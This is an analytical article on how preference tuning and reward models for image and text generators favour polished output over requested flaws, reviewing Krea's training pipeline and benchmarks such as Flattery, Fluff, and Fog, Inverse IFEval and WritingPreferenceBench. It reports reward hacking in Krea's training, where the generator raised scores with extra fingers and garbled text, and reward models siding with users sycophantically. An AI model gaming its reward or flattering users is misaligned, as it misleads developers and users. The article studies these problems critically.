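In-house annotators can recognise things that outside annotators would miss. Someone who has seen thousands of the model's portraits knows that it produces waxy skin by default, not because a user asked for it. But people working on one product probably also share some tastes, and Lee and colleagues don't report how many people voted or how often they disagreed.

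Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method used to learn from the votes, caused a separate problem. It makes the preferred picture more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the model before tuning, and its loss depends only on that relative change. If the tuned model is 1.5 times as likely as before to draw the preferred picture and 0.3 times as likely to draw the rejected one, the ratio is 5. The ratio is also 5 if the two figures are 0.5 and 0.1, so DPO treats the results as equally good, even though both pictures have become rarer in the second case. Lee and colleagues saw the model lower the likelihood of both pictures across different sets of preference data.

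Preference tuning could make a minority style rarer even if no annotator votes against it. If an annotator compares two grainy photographs and picks the better composed one, tuning may make both less likely, and grain along with them. Krea's model drifted away from what it had learned in pretraining and began to produce fine-scale artifacts. The team designed a variant called STPO, which modifies the DPO formula and adds a loss to limit the drift. The technical report describes STPO only in outline and gives no results for the same model tuned with and without it, so nobody outside Krea can tell how much variety it preserves.

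### Separate scores for separate questions

The last main stage is reinforcement learning. The model generates several images for each prompt, and training strengthens whatever made some score higher than others. Lee and colleagues combine four rewards: general aesthetics, prompt following, text rendering, and avoiding artifacts and structural errors.

To reward following the prompt, Krea breaks each prompt into requirements and has a judge model check the picture against each one, rather than give it one overall mark. A request for a street at dusk with heavy film grain, a red bus and no people might give four requirements. A clean picture that gets everything else right meets three of them, and an equally accurate picture with grain meets all four. The requested grain therefore earns points even if the aesthetic model scores it low.

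The reward for including grain may or may not outweigh the aesthetic penalty, depending on the weights, which Lee and colleagues don't publish. Suppose the total is the aesthetic score plus w times the share of items passed, and the aesthetic model prefers the clean picture by 0.85, the gap that fitted the 70:30 vote. With four items in the prompt, the grain item adds w/4, so the grainy picture scores higher only if w is above 3.4. With ten items, it adds w/10, and w has to be above 8.5. The penalty for ignoring any one request therefore shrinks as the user adds more, unless the aesthetic model also takes the prompt into account.

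A yes-or-no item also doesn't measure the amount of grain. If any visible grain passes and the aesthetic model scores smoother images higher, the image with the faintest passing grain gets the highest total. Similarly, in Guo and colleagues' tests, a generator tuned on PickScore still drew requested flaws but seemed to draw them more weakly. Items that distinguish light grain from heavy grain would reduce the problem.

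The choice of training prompts also matters, because the model learns from differences in score between images generated for the same prompt. Lee and colleagues therefore remove prompts that are always too easy or too hard, or give them less weight. If the model generates eight clean images for a prompt that asks for grain, all eight fail the checklist item for grain, so their scores on it don't teach the model to add grain. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a flaw that the model already produces sometimes, but the model has to learn to produce it in an earlier stage of training.

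The checklist covers only what the user wrote. The prompt "A street at dusk" produces no item about grain, so whether grain is rewarded depends on the aesthetic model, which Krea trained on the comparisons from the preference-tuning stage. That model's score reflects the taste of a small group instead of the pooled taste of strangers. A user who disagrees with both gains nothing from the change when the prompt is plain, and would need a personalised reward model, whose score depends on the user.

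### Telling a chosen distortion from a bad hand

Lee and colleagues found that rewarding only aesthetics and prompt following could lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in ways its developers didn't intend. The pictures looked plausible at first glance but had extra fingers, malformed limbs or garbled text. General vision-language judges often missed these errors, so the team trained a separate artifact model to detect them.

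Most users will be grateful for that, but some will ask for a puppet with six fingers, a Cubist portrait or a long exposure in which a dancer's arm blurs. These requests are rare, so a detector that ignored the prompt could get all of them wrong and still have high overall accuracy.

The technical report doesn't specify whether the artifact model receives the prompt. A simple test would be to score the same image of a six-fingered hand under a plain prompt and under one that asks for six fingers. If the penalty is the same, the artifact reward cancels some of the checklist reward, and the result again depends on the weights. This conflict should be smaller for film grain, since the artifact model mainly detects structural errors, but it could be larger for worn lettering on an old shop sign, which the text-rendering reward might also penalise.

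### A reward for variety

Many people type short prompts, so Krea 2 has a prompt expander, a language model that turns a phrase such as "a cat riding a bicycle" into a long description for the image model. When the user hasn't mentioned a style, the expander largely determines it. Lee and colleagues trained the expander with rewards for good pictures and for staying faithful to the request, and they warn that such an expander can converge on a single safe style that scores well.

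To prevent this, the team added a reward for variety. DINOv3, a vision network, converts each picture into a list of numbers, and similar pictures get similar lists. The expander gets a higher reward when the lists for a group of pictures are far apart. The team tried phasing this reward out during training, but variety quickly collapsed once the reward's weight became too small, so they kept it on throughout.

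A simplified calculation gives one reason why a weak variety reward might do nothing at all. Suppose a clean picture earns 1.0 and a grainy one 0.8, and the expander asks for grain with probability p. Two pictures for the same prompt then differ in style with probability 2p(1 − p). If variety has weight d, the average reward is

1 − 0.2p + 2dp(1 − p)

This is highest at p = 0.5 − 0.05/d when d is above 0.1. That makes 45% of the pictures grainy when d = 1 and 25% when d = 0.2. When d is 0.1 or below, the best choice is never to ask for grain.

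The reward includes any difference that DINOv3 detects, so four bicycles in different colours might score as high as three clean pictures and a grainy one. DINO networks are also trained partly to match pictures with blurred copies, so they may represent a sharp picture and a blurred one almost identically.

Variety still helps people who never stated their taste, as long as they can choose among several pictures. In a post reprinted in Releasebot's *Krea Release Notes*, Krea says repeated runs of the bicycle prompt produced paintings, old VHS photography, minimal illustrations and abstract shapes.

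Users can also bypass the expander by setting a "creativity" control to raw. Or they can supply pictures in the style they want and adjust how strongly these affect the result. A reference photograph can show how much grain someone wants, which is hard to describe.

### What outsiders can check

Almost all of this evidence is Krea's own description of its work. It explains how training could preserve a taste for grain, but it includes no controlled test of whether it did. The posts that Releasebot reprints pair prompts for "heavy vintage film grain" and "extremely grainy lo-fi VHS" with the results. Krea picked these examples, so they show that the model can produce grainy images when prompted, but not how often it does.

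Krea 2 has two main versions, Medium and Large. Krea says that Medium had extensive tuning and gives more consistent results, while Large had softer tuning and does especially well with motion blur, grain and low dynamic range. This difference suggests that heavy tuning may remove flaws. But Large is also more than twice the size of Medium, and Lee and colleagues switched to a different autoencoder for their larger models, so either change could explain some of the difference in fine texture.

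Lee and colleagues report a top-ten place on Artificial Analysis's text-to-image leaderboard and second place among independent labs, while Krea claims first place among independent labs on the model's code page. The leaderboard ranks models by pooled votes, so a high rank can't show that the model serves people whose preferences are usually outvoted. Informal reviews such as Why Try AI's *Hands-on with Krea 1*, which compared an earlier Krea model with GPT-4o, Seedream 3.0 and Imagen 4, each reflect one tester's judgment.

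A better test is possible because Krea has released both a base model, called Raw, and Turbo, a fast version intended for everyday use. Researchers could give both models the same prompts, with and without a request for grain, and measure how often each one produces grain and how heavy it is. They could then ask people who repeatedly choose grainy pictures which model's pictures they would keep. The comparison could not separate the effects of tuning from those of the process that made Turbo fast, but it would show whether Turbo had lost something that Raw could do.

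Krea 3, Krea's latest model, was released in October 2026 and edits existing pictures. Krea markets it partly on the promise that it changes only what the user asks. Someone who replaces the sofa in an old photograph presumably wants the grain to stay, so preserving the grain is part of making the edit correctly. In Guo and colleagues' redrawing test, FLUX.1 Krea cleaned up requested flaws. Researchers could adapt that test to Krea 3 without collecting any votes. They would only have to measure the grain before and after the edit in the parts of the photograph that the user didn't ask to change.

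## Text reward models and polished answers

A polished answer has bullet points, technical vocabulary and a confident tone, much as a polished image has smooth skin and soft focus. Raters may like these features too, just as they like attractive faces, so researchers have to show the same pairs of answers to people and text reward models to find out whether the models favour polish more than people do.

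*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing too readily) and vagueness.

### Two versions of one answer

The two answers in each pair address the same question and differ mainly in one feature. For a question about the benefits of exercise, the plain answer might refer to blood pressure and the jargon version to "hemodynamic homeostasis".

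GPT-4o produced the pairs by rewriting answers, which can introduce other changes, such as tidier grammar. To control for this, it rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The study compares the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so GPT-4o has edited both answers in each pair. Guo and colleagues had no such safeguard for their unhappy faces.

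The study used 100 questions for each feature. The questions for structure, jargon and length came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Three people judged each pair of those answers, and the majority decided. The questions for vagueness were about research on language processing, so three of the researchers used their own expertise to judge the answers, though they also knew what the study was designed to find.

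Four reward models then scored the pairs. All four were trained on the same comparison dataset, Skywork, so they are more like variations of one model than four independent tests.

| Feature | Reward models scored the inflated answer higher | Majority of people preferred it | Model and majority disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | 12.6% |
| Sycophancy | Less often than people | About 50% | 40.6% |
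| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Under 44% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | Over 50% |

Bharadwaj and colleagues report that reward models preferred the inflated answer in more than 60% of cases and disagreed with the human majority in about 40%. The results varied by feature. Reward models favoured lists as much as people did and flattery slightly less, but they clearly favoured length, jargon and vagueness more than people did.

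Three general language models prompted as judges instead chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, so a developer who replaces human raters with such a judge could introduce a bias the raters didn't have.

### How much of the disagreement is noise

The human votes were often close. In the study's measure of agreement, a unanimous vote counts as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. The average for length was 0.719, so only about 16% of the pairs had a unanimous vote. Three people flipping coins would be unanimous 25% of the time, though raters could also declare a tie, which makes unanimity rarer. A second panel would probably have reversed many of these verdicts, so even a perfect reward model would have contradicted the majority fairly often.

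However, noise can't explain the difference in overall rates. Careless voting pulls the human figure towards 50%, so people probably dislike padding more than the 33.7% figure indicates. The gap between 33.7% and 60.1% is therefore better evidence of a bias than the 40% rate of disagreement.

The comparison of rates also has a flaw, but correcting it strengthens this conclusion. A reward model counts as favouring the longer answer whenever it scores that answer higher, even slightly. If 54% of people preferred the longer answer in every pair, an accurate Bradley–Terry model would favour the longer one every time. An accurate model should therefore usually be more lopsided than the voters, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues treat matching the human rate as the ideal. Where most people prefer the plain answer, as with length and jargon, an accurate model should pick the inflated one even less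 often than they do.

The jargon result also depends on the audience. GPT-4o was instructed to write for technically proficient readers, but the raters were members of the public judging answers to ordinary questions. A cardiologist might well have preferred the technical version. The 20.9% therefore reflects the raters' taste when a request specifies no particular style, like the preference for a clean photograph.

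### From the training votes to the score

Bharadwaj and colleagues trace the biases to the comparisons in the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one answer had a list-like structure, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. A reward model could learn these associations and apply them too widely.

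In the matched pairs, the average correlation between an increase in a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. On average, the model tended to favor features that people slightly disfavored.

The explanation fits structure, but the reward models agreed with people on that feature. It also fits jargon, although an advantage of 54 to 46 is small. It doesn't fit vagueness, because the correlation between vagueness and human choices was about the same in the training sample as in the matched pairs, where people preferred specific answers. The votes apparently did little to train the models to favour vague ones.

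One possible reason is that the vague answers were also more structured. In the example Bharadwaj and colleagues publish, the specific answer is continuous prose and the vague one consists of short items, each with its own heading. A reward model that favours lists nine times in ten might choose the vague answer for its layout. If so, the matched pairs didn't fully separate vagueness from structure.

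A controlled experiment gives better evidence that training data can teach a reward model to prefer formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed every comparison containing a list from a training set. A reward model trained on the rest was almost neutral, preferring an answer with a list to the same answer without one 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the version with a list always won. The rate rose to 71.5% when these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% at 0.7%. For bold text, making such pairs 0.7% of the data raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

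The percentages make the models sound more fragile than they are. The original set had about 72,000 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500. But these were the only comparisons with any information about lists, and they all agreed. In a normal dataset, where perhaps a third of the answers contain lists, thousands of other pairs would dilute the effect of the same 500. The result is encouraging for rare tastes, because it shows that a few hundred consistent comparisons can teach a reward model something the rest of its data doesn't cover, and the rest of the data probably doesn't cover deliberate typos.

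Preference tuning against the biased reward models made generators use more lists and bold text, and the increase was larger when the generator kept producing new answers for scoring during training. Even tuning against the almost neutral reward model increased both somewhat. Adding a list is much easier than improving an argument, so a small reward for lists has a large effect.

### Exceptions that the model memorises

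A reward model can also fit its training votes without learning why people cast them. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same reward model 25 times on different parts of a dataset. Each comparison was in the training data 20 times and left out five times. Their measure of memorisation is

memorisation = P(correct when trained on the pair) − P(correct when the pair was left out)

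If a model gives the rater's choice a 90% chance when it has been trained on that pair but only 40% when it hasn't, the memorisation is 0.5, which means the model has stored the choice without learning a rule that predicts it.

In PRISM, one of the two datasets, the highly memorised pairs typically had short winning answers, some only a single word long. The reward models had learned that longer answers usually win and had memorised the exceptions. On new comparisons, they favoured longer answers again. Whether people want a short answer depends on the request; for example, they may want only one word in reply to a simple question. The models memorised examples of this preference without learning when it applies.

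They also picked up quirks in how researchers had built the datasets. PRISM contains answers from 21 language models, and the reward model's performance depended most on which of them wrote an answer. In the other dataset, Community, memorisation was high for one group of users with less formal education, almost all of whom the researchers had recruited in a second wave. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or topics that would explain the high memorisation.

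These are associations, and with only five held-out runs per pair, the individual estimates are noisy. The main experiments used a small model with a billion parameters, though a reduced version of the experiments with a larger model led to the same conclusions. A reward model trained on unusual tastes is best tested on people whose votes were not in its training data, because good accuracy on the training votes for rough or terse answers could be mostly memorization.

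### Repairing the data

More votes wouldn't have removed the preference for attractive faces, because the raters also preferred them. But the reward models' preferences on padding and jargon differed from people's choices, so training the models on new votes for matched pairs should help.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried a fix that needs no new votes. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer. They then trained the reward model further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, with the original winner still marked as the winner.

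Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Most of the gain came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by about 23 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17. Disagreement fell by only 3.4 points for length, and it rose by 4.7 for structure and 3.8 for sycophancy. With about 100 pairs per feature, those last three changes could all be due to chance.

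People favoured structured answers about as much as the reward models did, so training the models to penalise structure moved them away from human preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection. When they corrected for length, jargon and vagueness together and left the other two biases alone, the models' preferences were closer to people's. The models favoured the jargon version about 23% of the time, against 20.9% for people, and the longer version 45.2% of the time, against 33.7%.

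The added pairs include no case in which the inflated answer should be preferred. They can teach a model that jargon is bad, but not that it is good for a specialist. Adding prompts that ask for technical language, with the technical answer marked as preferred, would teach the model to distinguish specialists from general readers.

Deleting the suspect comparisons is simpler, but in Zhang and colleagues' data, removing every pair with bold text or a list eliminated 57% of the pairs, and the resulting reward model was worse on RewardBench. They did better with a model that splits its score into two parts. The parts are trained to predict the votes together, with a penalty that pushes everything related to formatting into one of them. Developers can then drop that part and use the other. This cut the preference for lists from 92.5% to about 54% with little loss of general accuracy.

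Their target was 50%, meaning indifference to formatting when the words are the same. This is reasonable for a score meant to measure content, but people aren't indifferent to formatting. In Chatbot Arena votes, winning answers contained lists more often than losing ones (39% against 32%), and Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters strongly preferred structured answers. A reward model that ignored formatting would therefore predict users' preferences less accurately.

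### Removing a direction inside the model

Newer reward models have different problems with length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They gave each model school maths problems with a wrong answer, a correct answer of about 170 words and a wordier correct answer of about 480. If a model scored only correctness, both correct answers would outscore the wrong one equally often.

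The oldest of the five reward models gave the wordy answers higher scores. Several newer ones gave them lower scores, sometimes low enough to rank a concise wrong answer above a wordy right one. The developers of these newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues suggest that they overcorrected.

Other biases were common to all five:

- **Confidence.** The models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began "I'm not entirely sure". Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer carried such a hedge.
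- **Agreement.** When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions they got right without the suggestion.
- **Position.** In multiple-choice questions, the place of the correct option in the list affected the score.
- **Style.** Scores rose or fell slightly with how typical a text was of a particular language model. The average correlation was only about 0.1, but some were between 0.2 and 0.4.

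Of these, the hedge is the closest to a valued flaw. It makes an answer less smooth, but a reader who has to rely on the answer may want one when the writer is unsure. Fein and colleagues compared the scores with correctness and did not ask people which answers they preferred. Raters may like confident answers too, so these results show that the models can mislead, but not that they favour confidence more than people do.

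Their correction works on the hidden state, the list of numbers that a reward model computes just before its final score. For length, they averaged the hidden states of many wordy answers and subtracted the average for concise answers to the same questions. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction p that roughly represents wordiness. They then replace each hidden state h with

h − α(p · h)p

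where p · h measures how far h points in that direction. With α = 1, the correction removes that component completely.

In a toy model, the hidden state has two numbers, one for wordiness and one for correctness, and the score is half the first plus the second. A wordy wrong answer at (2, 1) scores 2, and a concise right answer at (0, 1.5) scores 1.5. Setting the wordiness number to zero changes the scores to 1 and 1.5, so the right answer scores higher. If a newer model gave wordiness a negative weight, setting that number to zero would remove the penalty for wordiness.

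On the maths problems, the correction narrowed the gap in both kinds of model. Average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% on RewardBench 2, and rose from 62.1% to 62.8% when the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to new maths problems. Similar corrections reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models and the position effect in three.

The correction can also remove useful information. Fein and colleagues attached a low, medium or high confidence label to each answer and measured how well the highest-scoring label correlated with the model's actual accuracy. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, which did best when the correction was applied at half strength.

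Fein and colleagues couldn't fix sycophancy with this method, because reducing agreement with mistaken users also reduced agreement with users who were right or caused some other loss. They offer no fix for the style bias either, since it has many sources and depends on the prompt.

A preference for deliberate flaws would probably be another hard case, because the correction subtracts the same direction whatever the user asked for. Removing a direction for misspelling might stop a reward model from penalising typos in a plain answer, but it could also stop the model from rewarding typos that a user wanted.

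### Asking for typos

The benchmark *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests whether language models can follow instructions that go against their training. One of its eight categories, "Intentional Textual Flaws", contains requests for flawed writing. In one example, the user asks why people stop at red lights and wants an answer in exactly three sentences, with one typo in the first, two in the second and three in the third.

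The category has 43 questions in English and 43 in Chinese. Language models graded the answers, and after adjustments their grades matched those of human experts 98% of the time across the whole benchmark.

| Generator | English score | Chinese score |
|---|---|---|
| o3-high | 88.4 | 74.4 |
| GPT-5-high | 83.7 | 81.4 |
| Claude 4 Opus, thinking | 83.7 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 56.6 | 71.3 |
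| GPT-4.1 | 45.0 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, without thinking | 35.7 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 47.3 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, without thinking | 14.0 | 8.5 |

The conference version by Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) has the same scores for this category and no newer models, so the table covers generators from 2025 and provides little information about current ones.

A low score can come from miscounting rather than a bias towards correct spelling. Claude 4 Opus failed the traffic-light question because it put four typos in the last sentence instead of three. GPT-OSS-120B, asked to misspell six adjectives in a passage, changed too few, which could come from either the bias or losing track. Models that reason before answering do much better, which fits both explanations, since a draft lets them count the typos and override a habit of spelling correctly.

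Zhang, Lei and colleagues blame training data in which annotators wrote tidy, correct answers. They didn't compare the same generator before and after tuning, so the scores can't show how much the training contributed or whether a reward model played any part. They also say the instructions aren't meant to be useful in themselves, and compare them to the puzzles in an IQ test. A later benchmark, *ReFormBench* (2026), is more closely tailored to each model's own habits. It first records how the model formats an unrestricted answer, then tests it with instructions to use a different format.

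The nearest test of reward models covers instruction following in general. For *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) collected several answers to each of 842 instructions and had people check which requirements each answer met. Judge models then ranked the answers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance, the best dedicated reward model scored 0.133, which means it put roughly 57% of pairs in the right order. Gemini 3 Flash, a general model used as a judge, scored 0.513, or about 76% of pairs.

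In one way, the test was easier than a request for typos, because Wen and colleagues had annotators remove doubtful pairs, especially those in which the answer that broke the instructions had better style or writing quality. A request for flawed writing creates that conflict, because the answer that ignores the request will usually look better. Reward models that struggle even without this conflict seem unlikely to handle it well. Wen and colleagues sort the requirements into seven broad categories, such as format, content and style, but none is specific to deliberate errors.

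None of these studies reports whether reward models score the matching answer higher when a user asks for misspelled, rough or informal writing. The closest result on informality comes from a test in which users didn't ask for it. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues removed only the emojis from answers. One Bradley–Terry reward model scored the version with emojis higher just 15% of the time, while GPT-4 Turbo, used as a judge, chose it 87% of the time. In the reward model's training data, emojis were slightly more common in losing answers.

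A direct test would take little effort. As with the six-fingered hand, researchers could have reward models score two answers that differ only in their typos, with and without a request for typos. People should vote on the same pairs, and the prompts should include requests where the typos serve a purpose, such as a text message from a tired teenager for a short story. A writer who asks for that probably doesn't care about the exact number of typos, but will notice if there are none.

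## Creative writing with the errors removed

Requests for typos test whether a model can accept flaws. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) instead removed faulty texts from a collection of creative writing, then tested whether reward models could identify which of two clean texts people preferred. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, comes from ByteDance's AI research group and M-A-P, an open-source research community, and was first released in October 2025.

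Most of the models did little better than guessing. Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly learn to detect errors and are poor at recognising creativity, style and emotional effect. If they are right, a reward model might give a lower score to a rough sentence even if the roughness is deliberate. But the benchmark can't test that, because the screening removed the roughest texts, so it measures preference for originality among fairly clean ones.

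### Making the pairs

The benchmark has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in 51 categories, from poems and fantasy stories to product manuals. Two creative-writing instructors drafted the tasks, and 20 language models each wrote five answers per task. An automatic screen then removed about 15% of the answers for factual inconsistencies, clear departures from the task, or grammatical errors that made them hard to understand.

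Eleven trained annotators scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3. A score of 3 meant creative and publishable, 2 meant competent but predictable, and 1 meant formulaic. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point, and there was no obvious distraction such as a large difference in length.

Some faults remained after the screening. At least half of the losing Chinese texts scored 1 or lower, and the guidelines for a score of 1 include awkward word choice, a rigid template and even writing in the wrong language. The winning English texts are also longer, averaging 1,450 words against 840 for the losing ones, although Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length. A model that scores long answers higher could gain some accuracy from length alone.

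As with the votes on padded answers, noise in the labels limits how well any model can do. If 70% of qualified readers prefer story A to story B, the majority of a three-reader panel will choose A only 78% of the time. Requiring a gap in scores selects clearer cases, which probably raises the limit. But we can't say how high the limit is without knowing how often a new annotator would agree with the panel.

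### One model's 81.8%

Ying and colleagues tested scalar reward models, the kind described so far, which give each text a single score. They also tested generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

| Reward model | Type | English accuracy | Chinese accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
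| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The scalar models average 52.7%, and 14 general language models used as judges average 53.9%. The six results for generative reward models average 64.6%, or 58.1% without the best model. The paper's summary compares the scalar models and judges with a figure of 81.8% for generative reward models, which is the best model's score in the language where it scored higher.

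The best model's lead can't come from written reasoning alone, because the other two generative models also reason in writing. One of them is the same size and scores 25 points lower in English. The benchmark doesn't show what causes the gap.

The scalar models' scores also vary considerably around their average. RM-Mistral-7B gets 62.6% right in English, as good as the second-best generative model. That is far above chance, since random guessing on 1,200 pairs would almost never get more than 55% right. AceMath is an odd choice for this test because its developers built it to grade mathematics.

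AceMath and Skywork-Gemma have identical English results in all eight genres. This is almost certainly a copying mistake, and the table doesn't show which model the numbers belong to. Leaving out both English results raises the scalar average only to 54.7%, so the low average doesn't depend on the mistake.

The claim that models are wildly inconsistent between genres is weaker. AceMath scores 61.5% on Chinese role-playing but 18.2% on Chinese poetry, while Skywork-Gemma scores 81.8% on Chinese poetry. The poetry scores look like two and nine correct answers out of 11. The percentages for all eight Chinese genres fit a total of exactly 600 pairs, with 11 for poetry, 11 for scripts and 13 for role-playing. The paper gives a minimum of 20 pairs per category in each language, but 51 categories of that size would need 1,020 Chinese pairs.

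In 11 coin flips, one side comes up at least nine times about 7% of the time. If all 21 models were guessing, one or two scores that extreme would be unsurprising. A score of 33.9% on English fiction, a much larger genre, is harder to attribute to chance, but it comes from the duplicated results.

### No taste or a different taste

The judges' scores also varied widely around their 53.9% average. Doubao-1.5-Pro, a ByteDance model, matched the annotators on 68.7% of the English pairs, while OpenAI's o3 matched them on only 42.0% of the Chinese ones. Random guessing would almost never score that far below 50% on 600 pairs, so o3 seems to have preferred something that the annotators tended to mark down.

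A later test helps to distinguish judges with no stable preference from those with a different one. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on 263 of the pairs, showing each pair in both orders. Their average accuracy was about 58%. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, and Qwen3-32B scored highest at 63.9%. Giving the judges a list of criteria made little difference for most.

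Swapping the order of the two texts changed GPT-4o-mini's preference in 79% of pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's in 62% and Kimi-K2.6's in 11%. A judge whose preference changes is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it scores exactly 50% on that pair. Assuming the judges declared no ties, DeepSeek was right on about 72% of the pairs where its preference stayed the same, and Kimi was right on about 57% of the pairs where its own did.

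The two models have similar overall accuracies, 58.4% and 55.9%, but for different reasons. DeepSeek's choice often changes with the order in which the texts are presented, but when it stays the same, it usually matches the annotators' choice. Kimi usually makes the same choice in either order, but that choice matches the annotators' only slightly more often than not. A developer could therefore improve DeepSeek's accuracy by discarding judgments that change with the order, but this would do little for Kimi.

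### Missing errors or missing practice

Ying and colleagues infer that reward models rely on errors because the models reach 95% accuracy on the objective tasks in RewardBench but only 52.7% on these story pairs. However, the two tests also differ in their tasks, texts and labels, and reward models may have been trained on few comparisons between stories. A direct test would add errors to the losing story in each pair and measure how much accuracy rises.

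Other results suggest that practice matters a great deal. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) collected stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories from prompts and vote on each other's work. They kept stories with at least 10 upvotes and paired those whose votes differed by at least 25%. The story with more votes had to be the newer one, so its lead couldn't come from having been on the site longer. They also balanced the pairs so that the longer story won about half the time.

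They trained reward models on 43,827 of these pairs and tested them on 2,480 newer ones. A scalar model reached 78% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best judge without this training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A scalar model trained on stories can therefore learn a good deal about which stories people will like.

Fein and colleagues didn't screen the stories for grammar, so the model could have learned to spot mistakes. But when they read 50 pairs, they found grammatical errors in only some of the losing stories, and the errors didn't generally explain why those stories lost. Many of the losing stories were dry or confusing, and the winners often had a twist or a good joke.

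Reddit votes have their own bias, since the site's users are disproportionately male and educated. People may also vote for social reasons that have little to do with the writing. The 78% measures how well the model predicts one forum's favourites, and the model did less well elsewhere. Two OpenAI models wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst of each set. Crowd workers preferred its best story 57% of the time and its worst 41%. That margin is small for the top and bottom of 64 stories, though stories written by one model for one prompt may be hard to tell apart.

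*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit from training on fiction. In its test, models pick the best of four stories, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Existing reward models scored between 14.9% and 49.7%, and GPT-4o, the best of the general models used as judges, scored 66.3%. A reward model with eight billion parameters, trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories, scored 75.0%.

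One of these results does support the idea that models favour clean prose. GPT-4o was right 73.3% of the time when the winning story stood out mainly for its fluency, but only 63.7% when it stood out for creativity. Errors may therefore be part of the problem, even if inexperience with fiction explains more of it.

### Whether written reasoning helps

Ying and colleagues suggest that a model needs to reason in writing to predict subjective preferences. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), from a project at Alibaba, seems to confirm this. The researchers tested reward models on 500 pairs of story continuations labelled by professional screenwriters. Their generative models scored between 64.5% and 68.3%, while scalar models built from the same three language models scored between 51.8% and 54.1%.

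In LitBench, by contrast, Fein and colleagues found that a generative model trained to answer only "A" or "B" reached 78% accuracy, the same as the scalar model, while one trained to explain its choice first reached 72%.

The answer-only model separates the effect of written reasoning from the effects of a generative model's other features. The Alibaba comparison has no such model. Its generative models also received extra training that the scalar ones didn't, including about 1,400 examples with reasoning by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could explain part of the largest generative model's 14-point lead.

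Differences in how the models learned to reason may explain much of the conflict. LitBench trained its model to imitate explanations written by GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues also started with imitation, but then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own reasoning and was rewarded for correct verdicts. This second stage raised accuracy by about five or six points.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) makes a more direct comparison, starting with a four-billion-parameter model that judged stories with 60.0% accuracy. Imitating a larger model's reasoning raised this to 64.7%, whereas reinforcement learning raised it to 83.2%. Another model, trained on Reddit votes, supplied the right answers. Copying another model's reasoning seems to help a judge only a little, but practice at finding reasons that lead to the right verdict can help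 a lot.

There is little evidence that reasoning makes judges without special training more accurate. Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation between a judge's reasoning ability and its accuracy (r = 0.08). In the test by Chen and colleagues, turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning raised its average accuracy on the writing pairs from 61.1% to 63.8%, but with only 263 pairs, that gain could be due to chance.

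### From judging stories to training writers

A judge that predicts votes well may not be the best one for training a writer. Raychev and colleagues tested this in October 2026, starting with a large judge trained on LitBench's votes. It agreed with 79% of the votes they had held back. They used its verdicts to train smaller judges, some that reasoned before answering and some that answered immediately. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the large judge more often.

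The smaller judges then trained story generators. Each generator wrote two stories for a prompt, the small judge chose one, and direct preference optimisation adjusted the generator. The process repeated with new stories, while the large judge rated the generator's progress.

The answer-only judges now produced the higher-rated generator in seven of eight settings. At their best points, their generators led by an average of 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. In five of the eight settings, the lead was too large to attribute to which comparisons happened to be sampled. Within a single training run, a more accurate judge could also train a worse generator. One reasoning judge trained a better generator at 79.2% accuracy than it did later in the run, at 82.3%.

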